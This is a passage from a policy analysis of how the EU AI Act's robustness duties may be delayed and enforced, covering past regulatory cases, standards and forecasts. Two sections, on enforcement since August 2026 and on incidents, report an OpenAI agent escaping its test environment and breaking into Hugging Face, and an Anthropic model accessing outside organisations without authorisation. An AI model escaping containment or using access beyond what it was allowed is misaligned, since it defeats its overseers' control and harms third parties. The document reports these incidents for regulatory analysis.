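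The researchers then used the results to model how the regulator normally chose which plants to inspect. The regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The experiment provides direct evidence that random inspections had a weak effect, but the threefold difference depends on the model. The regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, and the model suggests that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

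This study is closer than the American research to a situation where every firm breaks the rules, since pollution in India remained high despite strict rules. It suggests that selective enforcement can work even where many firms break the law. An AI authority would need some measure of harm to choose its targets well, and could begin with products that are easy to attack and affect many people.

Punishing one firm can also change how others behave. Shimshack and Ward, in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, for instance from 3% to 1%. The fine deterred other mills almost as much as the fined one, which the economists attribute to the regulator's reputation for strict enforcement. They detected no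 effect from sanctions without a fine. This weakens the case for the lower steps of the pyramid, although warnings may work better when managers know that fines follow.

A fine may have less effect on other firms in an industry where everyone is in breach. About 98% of the mills already met their limit on suspended solids, so a manager who read about a fine knew how to avoid one. AI providers could learn how to avoid a fine if one of them were fined for leaving out a defence that its competitors already use, but not if it were fined for failing to stop an attack that nobody can stop.

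A well-chosen case can also settle, for a whole industry, how a vague law should be interpreted, as the Belgian case against IAB Europe did. An authority that wants a useful precedent should choose a typical breach with clear evidence, even if a case against another firm would attract more publicity.

The main objection to selective enforcement is that it is arbitrary. If ten firms sell tools with the same flaw and only one is fined, the other nine may gain customers at its expense despite committing the same breach. The fined firm will get little help from the courts, because the EU's Court of Justice has long held that nobody can rely on an unlawful act committed in someone else's favour, but a lawful fine can still be unfair.

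Regulators also tend to notice famous firms, such as the technology companies that received the largest GDPR fines. These companies are often sensible targets because they handle the data of hundreds of millions of people. But the most harmful hiring tool may come from a company that few applicants have heard of. An authority with few lawyers may instead prefer to target small firms that cannot afford to appeal.

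Published criteria reduce both risks. OSMP asked about ten merchants whose fraud rates were regularly above average to submit plans for safer phone and postal payments, and it monitors each plan through to completion. It did similar work with a few merchants on subscriptions and other merchant-initiated payments. Fraud on those payments fell from €314 to €222 per €100,000 in 2025. OSMP partly attributes the fall to this work, but a comparison with similar merchants it did not work with would be more convincing.

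Finally, firms that hear nothing from the authority may conclude that it tolerates their breach. The authority can prevent this by telling them the date when it will start enforcing the rule against them, as the French privacy regulator in effect did in its cookie campaign.

### Which design features have support

The evidence is best for rules that firms know how to meet, and the ratings below apply to those rules. For a requirement that no known technique can satisfy, every rating would be weaker except the one for limits on harmful uses.

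| Design feature | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the likely worst offenders first | Fairly strong | Duflo and colleagues' experiment and model; the regulator needs good measurements |
| Treat repeat offenders more severely | Moderate to strong | Blundell and colleagues' simulations from a very large sample, and Harrington's theory |
| Fine some firms publicly, not only warn them | Moderate | Shimshack and Ward's study of one industry that mostly complied |
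| End relief on a fixed date with an immediate consequence | Moderate | Card payments and the MiFID II identifiers; neither had a control group |
| Make relief depend on steps within a firm's control | Moderate | Card payment plans and train control milestones; firms might have acted anyway |
| Restrict the most harmful uses when removal is not believable | Weak to moderate | French payment limits, where a compliant method already existed |
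| Bring test cases to clarify a vague duty | Weak | A few legal histories |
| Raise penalties with time | Weak | Mainly theory |

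## How have AI rules been delayed or softened so far?

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties once, so no provider has yet had to meet the robustness requirement. The main official reason, as with MiFID II, was that public bodies and standards writers were late.

### The missing standards

According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI. The Act was not final until mid-2024, so their experts had to start on the technical details while negotiators were still changing the requirements. The standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one in August.

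The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a provider uses to control its work. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). EN 18286 appears to be the only standard cited for the Act so far. A firm that follows it can presume that its procedures comply, but not that its product meets the Act's robustness requirements.

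Luxembourg's standards authorities counted 35 European AI standards and related documents still in development in July (Portail Qualité, *AI ACT and Standardization*, 2026). DIN, the German standards body, publishes the status of the two that matter most for Article 15 in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and a separate entry on the cybersecurity draft (DIN, 2026).

| Standard | Latest known stage |
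|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Draft; public comments closed on 15 July 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft |
| Robustness (planned EN 18229-5) | Separate project begun on 4 August 2026 |

The robustness project can draw on an earlier draft in which the experts covered robustness and accuracy together, but time is short. The quality management draft went out for public comment at the end of October 2025, and the Commission cited the finished standard eleven and a half months later. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to go out for comment by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the first duties apply in December 2027. The cybersecurity standard could be ready by about May 2027.

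One earlier standard is weak evidence for a forecast, and robustness is probably harder to standardise than management procedures. A standard could arrive on time if it mainly required firms to choose metrics, run tests and record the results, but the experts would need longer to agree on how often a hiring tool may fail under attack.

Many of these experts work for companies that will have to follow the standards, and outsiders cannot easily see how they reach their decisions. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

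### From a moving start date to a fixed one

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, originally tying the duties' start date to the availability of standards. Providers of systems for listed uses would have had six months to comply after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate support, such as guidelines, were available. Providers of AI in regulated products would have had twelve months. Without that confirmation, the duties would still have applied from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

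If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 March 2027, makers of hiring tools would have had to comply by 1 September, three months earlier than they do now. Firms would not have had to comply without guidance before the final dates, but they could not have known their deadlines much more than six months ahead. The arrangement would also have given companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly.

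Parliament and the Council dropped the link and kept only the two final dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

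A provider that stopped preparing in November 2025 took a risk, since the old deadline stood until the last week. The deadline then moved, so that provider was no worse off than one that had finished on time.

The new dates are firmer than the Commission's moving date because only another law can change them. But the regulation does not make the standards more certain to arrive. Under a recital, the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time", but the recital sets no consequence if it fails. The Commission's guidance on how providers should monitor their products after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first duties apply.

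### Did firms need more time?

The main argument for delay, as the law firm Cooley summarises it, is that under the original timetable companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. A small provider might have paid engineers and lawyers to work out an "appropriate" level of robustness, only for a standard to set a different level a year later.

But Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, points out that firms can legally comply without standards. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, she argues that delays by national governments mattered more, because the Act cannot work without national authorities to enforce it, and not all of them were in place.

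Her point supports some delay, since a duty that nobody enforces puts careful firms at a disadvantage. It also suggests that the pressure should have been on governments. The EU gave firms another 16 months for listed uses, but it could not be sure that governments would use the time to finish setting up their authorities.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the delay does not address the Act's real problems, most of which concern its design. For example, the standards are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so one that suits hospitals may be nearly meaningless for schools. Few inspection bodies are competent to assess a product under several EU laws at once. She expects that some providers will still be waiting for a standard when the new deadline arrives, and that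 the uncertainty will favour firms with the most money and lawyers.

Raposo is right that a later date does not settle what Article 15 requires, but she understates what extra time can do. The quality management standard appeared in the Official Journal ten weeks after the original deadline, so firms that want to use it benefited from the delay. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to ask for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws. This should ease one of the problems Raposo describes.

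Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but groups that want stricter rules opposed the delay too. In a joint analysis introduced in *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and other organisations object that the deal delays safeguards, weakens transparency and creates new loopholes. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. These figures show who had access to officials, but they don't establish whose arguments persuaded them.

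### Narrower duties for products

The Digital Omnibus also reduced the number of products that the high-risk requirements cover directly. A component now counts as a "safety component" only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety, or if its failure would endanger people. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient will usually fall outside the definition.

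Machinery, such as factory robots, moved to a separate regime. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime. The protection formally stays the same, but the robustness duty for factory robots now depends on the Commission finishing those requirements on time. Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's negotiations, had warned in an interview with Soares that moving AI rules into product laws could delay standards in those sectors.

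### Systems already on the market

Some systems on sale in December 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk duties. Under Article 111, a system already on the market before the date the duties start to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For systems sold to private customers, the exemption has no end date, although the regulation calls it a "grace period".

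The exemption for systems already on the market covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a CV-sorting tool on 1 December 2027, it can sell 10,000 more after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The US Clean Air Act was stricter in this respect. Its limits applied to all new cars from a given model year, so a manufacturer could not keep selling an old design that exceeded them.

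The original AI Act already let systems launched before 2 August 2026 stay outside the high-risk rules. The postponement delayed that cut-off by 16 months for listed uses and, on the most natural reading, by two years for AI in regulated products. Every system launched in those extra months can also stay outside the rules.

Critics expect companies to take advantage of this. The Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky told Soares that the timetable encourages companies to launch the riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations. Caroli gave the example of a hiring system that "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". These predictions date from April 2026, before the law was final, and there are no figures yet on how many companies have brought launches forward.

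The exemption is worth less to a company that needs to keep changing its product. Suppose complying would cost a provider €500,000, and leaving its tool's design unchanged would cost it €200,000 a year in lost sales. Freezing the design would save the provider money for two years, but by the end of the third it would have lost €600,000 in sales, more than the cost of complying. Many tools built on language models will probably not keep the exemption for long, because model developers regularly retire old versions, and replacing the model may well count as a significant change.

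The same condition could make some systems less safe. A small security patch probably does not change a system's design significantly, but switching to a much more robust model might, so a provider that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to stay with the weaker model. Legislators could have avoided this in Article 111 by letting providers keep the exemption after changes that only improve security, or by making the exemption temporary for everyone.

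Exempt systems must still comply with the AI Act's bans and with other laws, including the GDPR and anti-discrimination rules. But a job applicant ranked unfairly by a manipulated hiring tool could not rely on the robustness duty.

### A softer start for general-purpose models

The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. But the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

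The Commission was also lenient with companies that signed the code of practice. It published the code in July 2025, only weeks before the duties began, and knew that signatories could not do everything at once. It announced that for the first year it would not treat signatories as having broken the code merely because they had not yet implemented every commitment. It would assume they were acting in good faith and help them comply. From August 2026 it would enforce the duties in full, with fines if necessary.

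The year without fines was a grace period written into the law, and it applied to every provider. The Commission's promise was conditional relief, but the condition was weak because a company only had to sign the code. Still, the relief had a fixed end, and signing gave the AI Office a list of commitments to check.

These duties began without any harmonised standards. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. It presents the code as a comparable tool, though the code does not carry the same legal presumption as harmonised standards. The EU could therefore start these technical duties on time by using a code that took less than a year to write.

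Doing the same for high-risk systems would have been harder. Only a few companies develop the most advanced general-purpose models, and most have large legal and technical teams. High-risk providers include many small firms in unrelated fields, and a single code for medical software and exam scoring would have had the problem Raposo describes. But the Commission could have written a short interim code for one common use, such as hiring, and kept the original date for that use.

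### South Korea, Colorado and China

South Korea kept its start date but postponed the fines. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, with fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and to investigate companies during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. This open-ended grace period gives companies less reason to hurry than the fixed end date ESMA set for missing LEIs, because a company that expects an extension can keep waiting. Even once the fines begin, they may be too small to change a large company's plans much.

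In Colorado, delay led to a weaker law. The state passed an AI law in May 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI helps decide matters such as hiring or lending. The law was due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators failed to agree on changes to the text and moved the date to the end of June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and mostly requires companies to tell people when they use AI in such decisions and to explain the decision when it goes against the person.

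A company that had built a full compliance programme for the first law had therefore done much more than it needed to. Companies that waited avoided this extra work, even if they could have complied, and others may remember this when the next deadline approaches. The Colorado case does not show that companies waited on purpose, but they got permanent relief rather than just a later deadline, and that outcome makes strategic delay worthwhile.

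China changed its accuracy requirement for generative AI before it took effect. In April 2023, its internet regulator published draft rules requiring generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final rules, which took effect that August, instead require providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable. The draft also gave providers three months after a report of prohibited content to retrain the model so that it would not produce such content again. The final version still mentions retraining but sets no such deadline.

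In the final rules, the regulators kept the ban on content that threatens state power or national unity, even though a developer cannot fully guarantee that a model will never produce it. But they replaced the duty to achieve accuracy with a duty to make an effort towards it. The EU could do the same for robustness by stating in Article 15 that a provider complies if it uses the best available defences. The Digital Omnibus left that article's wording unchanged, so authorities and courts will have to decide how strictly to interpret it.

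## How are the AI Act's robustness duties likely to be enforced?

Earlier cases suggest that large fines for weak robustness are unlikely in the first two years. The table lists twelve technical rules that firms failed to meet, with the year each rule was first due.

| Case | Why firms fell short | Formal response | Years from original deadline to first major sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
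| US car emissions, 1975 | No mass-produced technique | One-year suspension with interim limits, then later dates | None known | Converters from 1975; full limits five to six years late |
| US train control, 2015 | Not ready | Later date, with extra time for railways that met milestones | None known | Complete in December 2020 |
| Bank risk data (BCBS 239), 2016 | Not ready; compliance hard to judge | None; supervisors pressed banks one by one | 4.8 | 2 of 31 banks fully compliant in 2022 |
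| MiFID II, 2017 | Systems and rules not ready | One-year postponement | None known | Began on the new date with incomplete data |
| Client codes (LEIs), 2018 | Some clients not ready | Six months of conditional relief | None known | Relief ended on time |
| Advertising auctions, 2018 | No good way to control data once sent | Six months to change (UK) | 3.7 | Better consent pop-ups; auctions continued |
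| Card payment checks, 2019 | Not ready | Conditional relief until the end of 2020 | None known | Most payments complied by April 2021 |
| Medical device certificates, 2020 | Too few inspectors; late applications | Repeated postponement, later with conditions | None known | Certification still under way |
| Data transfers to the US, 2020 | No lawful method for many services | None | 2.8 | A new arrangement made transfers lawful |
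| French cookie banners, 2021 | Unwilling | Grace period | 0.8 | Google added a "Reject all" button |
| ChatGPT's accuracy, 2022 | No reliable way to correct a model | Ban, then conditional return | 0.3 | Users could request erasure; no fine over accuracy |
| Bank trading capital (FRTB), 2025 | Cost and competition | Two postponements, then three years of relief | None known | No extra capital required before 2030 if the relief stands |

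The count starts at the end of the grace period for cookie banners and at the service's launch for ChatGPT. The sanction for bank data is the US fine on Citigroup, whose problems went well beyond BCBS 239.

The table has only twelve cases, and they are not independent, since five come from financial regulation and four from European privacy law. It includes only cases where firms failed visibly enough to leave audits, surveys or court rulings, so an industry that quietly met a hard deadline would not appear. The table can therefore show what tends to happen after an industry fails, but not how often industries fail.

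Authorities imposed a major sanction within two years in only two cases, cookie banners and ChatGPT, and in both the companies could make changes within weeks. In five cases, authorities or legislators moved the deadline, and in three of those (cars, medical devices and bank capital) they moved it again.

### What national authorities can do

Most providers of listed high-risk systems will assess their own products, so no outsider has to see a hiring tool's robustness tests before the tool goes on sale. A market surveillance authority will see them only if it asks for them afterwards.

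Some countries do not yet have such an authority, although the deadline for appointing one was August 2025. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's essay, reports that the Commission's list of national contacts still had several gaps on 7 September, and that more appointments were awaiting final approval. Ireland is further ahead, having set up a national AI Office with its own chief executive at the end of July, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

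An appointed authority may still lack engineers. In September the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, discussed sending national staff on temporary placements to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI in the EU's own institutions (The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity*, 2026). This may be because some authorities have too few experienced staff.

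National authorities have wide legal powers. They can demand documents, datasets and, under certain conditions, source code. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to them. But how much the authorities learn will depend on their access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish testers who can only query a system from those who can also inspect the model's internal workings or the company's own test results. If a hiring tool runs on another firm's model, the authority may get the tool provider's documentation but struggle to inspect the model itself.

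Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include grave harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. If an applicant manipulated the tool into ranking honest rivals lower, that might not qualify, and the provider might never notice it.

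If an authority finds that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must order the provider to fix or withdraw the system within at most 15 working days. If the provider fails to act, the authority can ban the system in its own country, and other countries then have three months to object. A provider can add a missing document or a known defence in 15 working days but can't invent a new defence. An authority that does not want to remove a system may therefore avoid opening this procedure over an attack nobody knows how to stop.

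### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission's AI Office will receive the serious incident reports for the systems it alone supervises, and it can inspect the companies behind them remotely or on site. Orrick notes that the Office can also make a company pay the costs if it establishes a breach.

For the models themselves, the Commission can take these steps:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
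2. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and the developer must give them access.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it.
4. It can open proceedings and send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer may see the file and reply in writing.
5. It can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

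The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information or giving misleading answers, so it does not have to go through every step. The detailed rules for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. These rules also set time limits for bringing cases.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If ten developers each sent 2,000 pages, those 40 people would each have 500 pages to read before they tested anything.

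### Enforcement since August 2026

On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. His firm represents model developers before the Office, so he saw this first-hand. In the requests, the Office assumed that developers had used the preparation time to draw up their documents and either sign the code of practice or find another way to comply. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about Article 55.

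The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. Those companies could become a useful source of information about robustness because they see how those models fail.

In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. By late November, the Commission had asked both for further information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under the Act so far.

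None of this enforces Article 15, which does not apply yet. The agenda for the AI Board's September meeting covered the Commission's enforcement work, recent incidents, cooperation between market surveillance authorities and the new transparency duties. The published accounts of that meeting do not mention robustness in high-risk systems. In November, member states were still comparing their experience of appointing authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

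### Forecasts

The probabilities below are judgements made in early December 2026, not the output of a model. If the EU postpones the duties again, the later dates in the table should move by the length of the delay.

| Forecast | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The EU does not postpone the duties for listed uses again before 2 December 2027 | 75% | A new law that sets a later date |
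| By June 2028, the Commission or at least five national authorities announce a lenient first period for high-risk systems | 60% | No such announcement by then |
| The first robustness standard cited in the Official Journal sets no general pass mark for resisting attacks | 85% | A standard with such a pass mark |
| The first published penalty under the high-risk rules concerns paperwork, classification or a failure to answer the authority | 80% | A first penalty for a weak or missing defence |
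| No authority fines a provider for weak robustness or cybersecurity under Article 15 before 2031 | 60% | Such a fine by the end of 2030 |
| The first such fine follows an incident that the public already knew about | 75% | A fine that began with a routine inspection or a researcher's test |
| The first fine above €1 million under the high-risk rules falls on a company with a turnover above €1 billion | 75% | A first fine of that size on a smaller company |
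| At least ten of the 27 member states publish no fine or binding order under the high-risk rules before 2030 | 85% | Eighteen or more states that have published one |

### Will the date move again?

In the earlier cases, three out of five postponements were followed by another, which would suggest a 60% chance of another postponement here. The chance seems lower for the AI Act's listed uses because the deadline will not leave the market without products. Makers of medical devices could not sell them without certificates from overstretched inspectors. Most providers of hiring or exam-scoring tools can assess themselves, even without a standard, and can keep selling older systems whose design stays the same. They will therefore find it harder to argue that the deadline would cause shortages.

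There is also little time for another postponement. The Digital Omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, so a law that took as long would have to be proposed by about the end of March 2027. But the EU can move faster, as it did in 2025 when it postponed its sustainability reporting duties in under two months. If the Commission has proposed nothing by September 2027, the chance of another postponement should fall below 5%.

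The Commission is still preparing for the current start date of 2 December 2027. It is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for a related duty that starts the same day, under which some users of high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's rights. This is weak evidence that the date will hold, because officials would prepare for the legal date even if they privately expected it to change.

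The duties for AI in regulated products are more likely to be delayed again, with perhaps a 40% chance before August 2028. Some manufacturers of these products need outside inspectors unless they follow standards that do not exist yet.

Even if the duties take effect on schedule, authorities may announce that they will enforce them lightly at first. The Commission did this for companies that signed its code of practice, and South Korea did it for everyone. Authorities can make such an announcement without a new law, and those short of staff have their own reasons to do so.

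### What will providers have to show?

The robustness standard will probably specify how providers should choose tests, run them and record the results, but let providers set most of the pass thresholds. Article 9 of the Act already lets them set their own thresholds, and a single threshold could not suit exam scoring, border control and surgery.

Research on auditing supports the same conclusion. Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 publications and surveyed 128 practitioners to find out what a robustness audit should cover. They identified 44 general requirements, such as defining the system's scope and stating the limits of the evidence. These specify what an auditor should examine, but the required level of robustness still depends on the system. The researchers have not yet tested whether their requirements work in real audits.

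Documented testing could be useful if a standard required providers to test against a current list of known attacks and explain every failure, because a weak product would then be hard to defend. It would be much less useful if providers could choose easy attacks. The standard will probably arrive late, with perhaps a 15% chance that the Commission cites one before December 2027.

### Whom will authorities pursue first?

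Authorities will probably start with breaches that they can prove without testing a system. The Act has a separate, simpler procedure for formal faults such as a missing declaration of conformity, an unregistered system or unavailable technical documents, which an official can check in an afternoon. To prove that a hiring tool is not robust enough, the authority has to test it, decide what level of robustness is "appropriate" and probably defend that decision in court. Italy's privacy authority had a similar choice with ChatGPT, and its eventual fine did not concern the accuracy of the answers.

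Some early cases may involve companies that wrongly decided their product was not high-risk. These cases would matter more than cases about missing forms, because such a company may have done no robustness testing.

A 40% chance of an Article 15 fine by the end of 2030 seems reasonable. That date is just over three years after the duties begin, and authorities imposed a major sanction that quickly in three of the twelve past cases in the table, or 25%. The chance should be somewhat higher here because authorities in 27 countries can each bring a case, and because the article also covers cybersecurity, where a missing defence is fairly easy to prove.

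The first fine, whatever its size, could easily fall on a small company. The GDPR produced hundreds of small fines in countries such as Slovakia, and few people outside those countries noticed. Large fines are more likely to fall on large companies, partly because of the cap for small and medium-sized firms, under which a fine of €1 million requires a turnover of at least €33 million. Large companies also affect more people and attract more complaints. The AI Office supervises several of them directly, so a small national authority would not have to take them on.

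Enforcement will almost certainly vary between countries. Ireland and France accounted for 88% of GDPR fines by value in 2025, even though every member state had had an authority for years. Under the AI Act, some countries are starting without one. Companies are also unevenly spread, so a country that issues few fines is not necessarily neglecting its duties. But if ten countries have issued no fine or order after two years, providers there will have little reason to fear one.

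### Do incidents speed up enforcement?

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office sent its first requests within weeks, and on 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its expert panel to discuss loss of control over models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

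The Office's powers began on 2 August regardless of the incidents, so the timing doesn't show that the incidents triggered enforcement. Its first requests also covered ordinary matters such as documentation and, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, copyright. The incidents more clearly influenced the later questions, which concerned how the companies contain and monitor their models.

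The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, so lawyers dispute whether it covers an agent that escapes from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises this problem. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended use, not accidents. The Commission could instead ask whether the company properly assessed the risks of models it had already released, which Article 55 clearly covers.

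An incident also cannot speed up enforcement if the authorities do not know about it. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records in June and its developer told nobody until September, no authority could act in between. The AI Act's 15-day reporting limit should shorten such gaps for high-risk systems, if the company notices the incident and judges it serious.

The history of train control shows that incidents may affect legislation more than compliance. Congress acted within weeks of the Los Angeles crash, but the railways took twelve years to finish installing the technology, and Congress postponed the deadline even after the later crash in Philadelphia.

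An incident would probably help enforcement of Article 15 most by making a breach easier to prove. It is hard for an authority to show in the abstract that a system lacks an "appropriate level" of robustness. If a known attack has caused a medical system to give dangerous advice, the authority can ask why the provider had no defence against it. Enforcement will therefore favour cases where the harm is visible, and manipulated hiring tools may never produce a visible incident.

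### Where the earlier cases are a poor guide

A company gets an LEI once, and a car maker can keep fitting a converter that works, but robustness needs continual work because attackers look for new weaknesses after every fix. Owotogbe and colleagues note that test results also go out of date when the model, its data or its surroundings change. This pushes authorities towards checking whether providers keep testing and repairing their products, and away from punishing individual failures. It also makes a fixed grace period less useful, since providers will not have solved the problem by the time the period ends.

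Harm from AI systems can also arrive much faster than the losses of the American thrifts, which built up over years. An attack on an AI system can spread online within hours, so a product that seemed tolerable may quickly become unsafe. This speed makes strict emergency action, including temporary bans, more likely after an attack. It has less effect on enforcement beforehand, when the authority sees only a risk.

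AI also changes faster than banks' computer systems or car engines did. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in 2023, and providers may still be applying the robustness standard to very different models in 2030. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply even if the standard doesn't cover a new kind of attack, which weakens enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper problem with agents, because the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and each company's role is clear. But faster progress can also make enforcement stricter. If a defence that was rare in 2026 becomes standard practice, authorities will find it easier to act against providers that still lack it.

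Many high-risk systems will depend on a few model developers. If 200 hiring tools ran on four models, with 50 tools on each, a weakness in one model could put 50 products in breach at once. An authority would hesitate to withdraw them all, just as bank supervisors hesitated when many banks failed together. But the AI Office could improve all 50 products by persuading one developer to repair its model. Concentration therefore makes product bans less likely and action against model developers more attractive. That action would probably rely on Article 55, so hiring tools could become more robust without any cases under Article 15.

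### What could make enforcement stricter or weaker

The best case for stricter enforcement is that authorities already have enough law and evidence to act against the worst products. FAR.AI's comparison of AI models showed that some developers leave out defences that their competitors use. If researchers found similar gaps in hiring tools in 2028, they could send the results to an authority as a complaint. The authority could order the provider to add the missing defence within 15 working days, and fine it if it refused, without having to decide how robust a perfect tool should be.

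Political pressure could strengthen enforcement. In September Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, complained that enforcement was not at the level he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use every available measure, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims rather than rely on them. A serious accident in Europe would make these demands much harder to ignore.

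Weaker enforcement than forecast seems more likely than stricter enforcement, because several conditions that favor it already exist. There is no robustness standard, some countries have no enforcement authority, and older systems are exempt as long as their design stays largely unchanged. Providers decide for themselves whether their product is high-risk, and courts may annul the first fines, as they did with those on Amazon and OpenAI. The Commission also fears that strict rules would hurt European companies if other countries do not adopt them. Enforcement could be weak even if no authority decides to be lenient, because authorities could spend the first years answering complaints about paperwork and never test a product.
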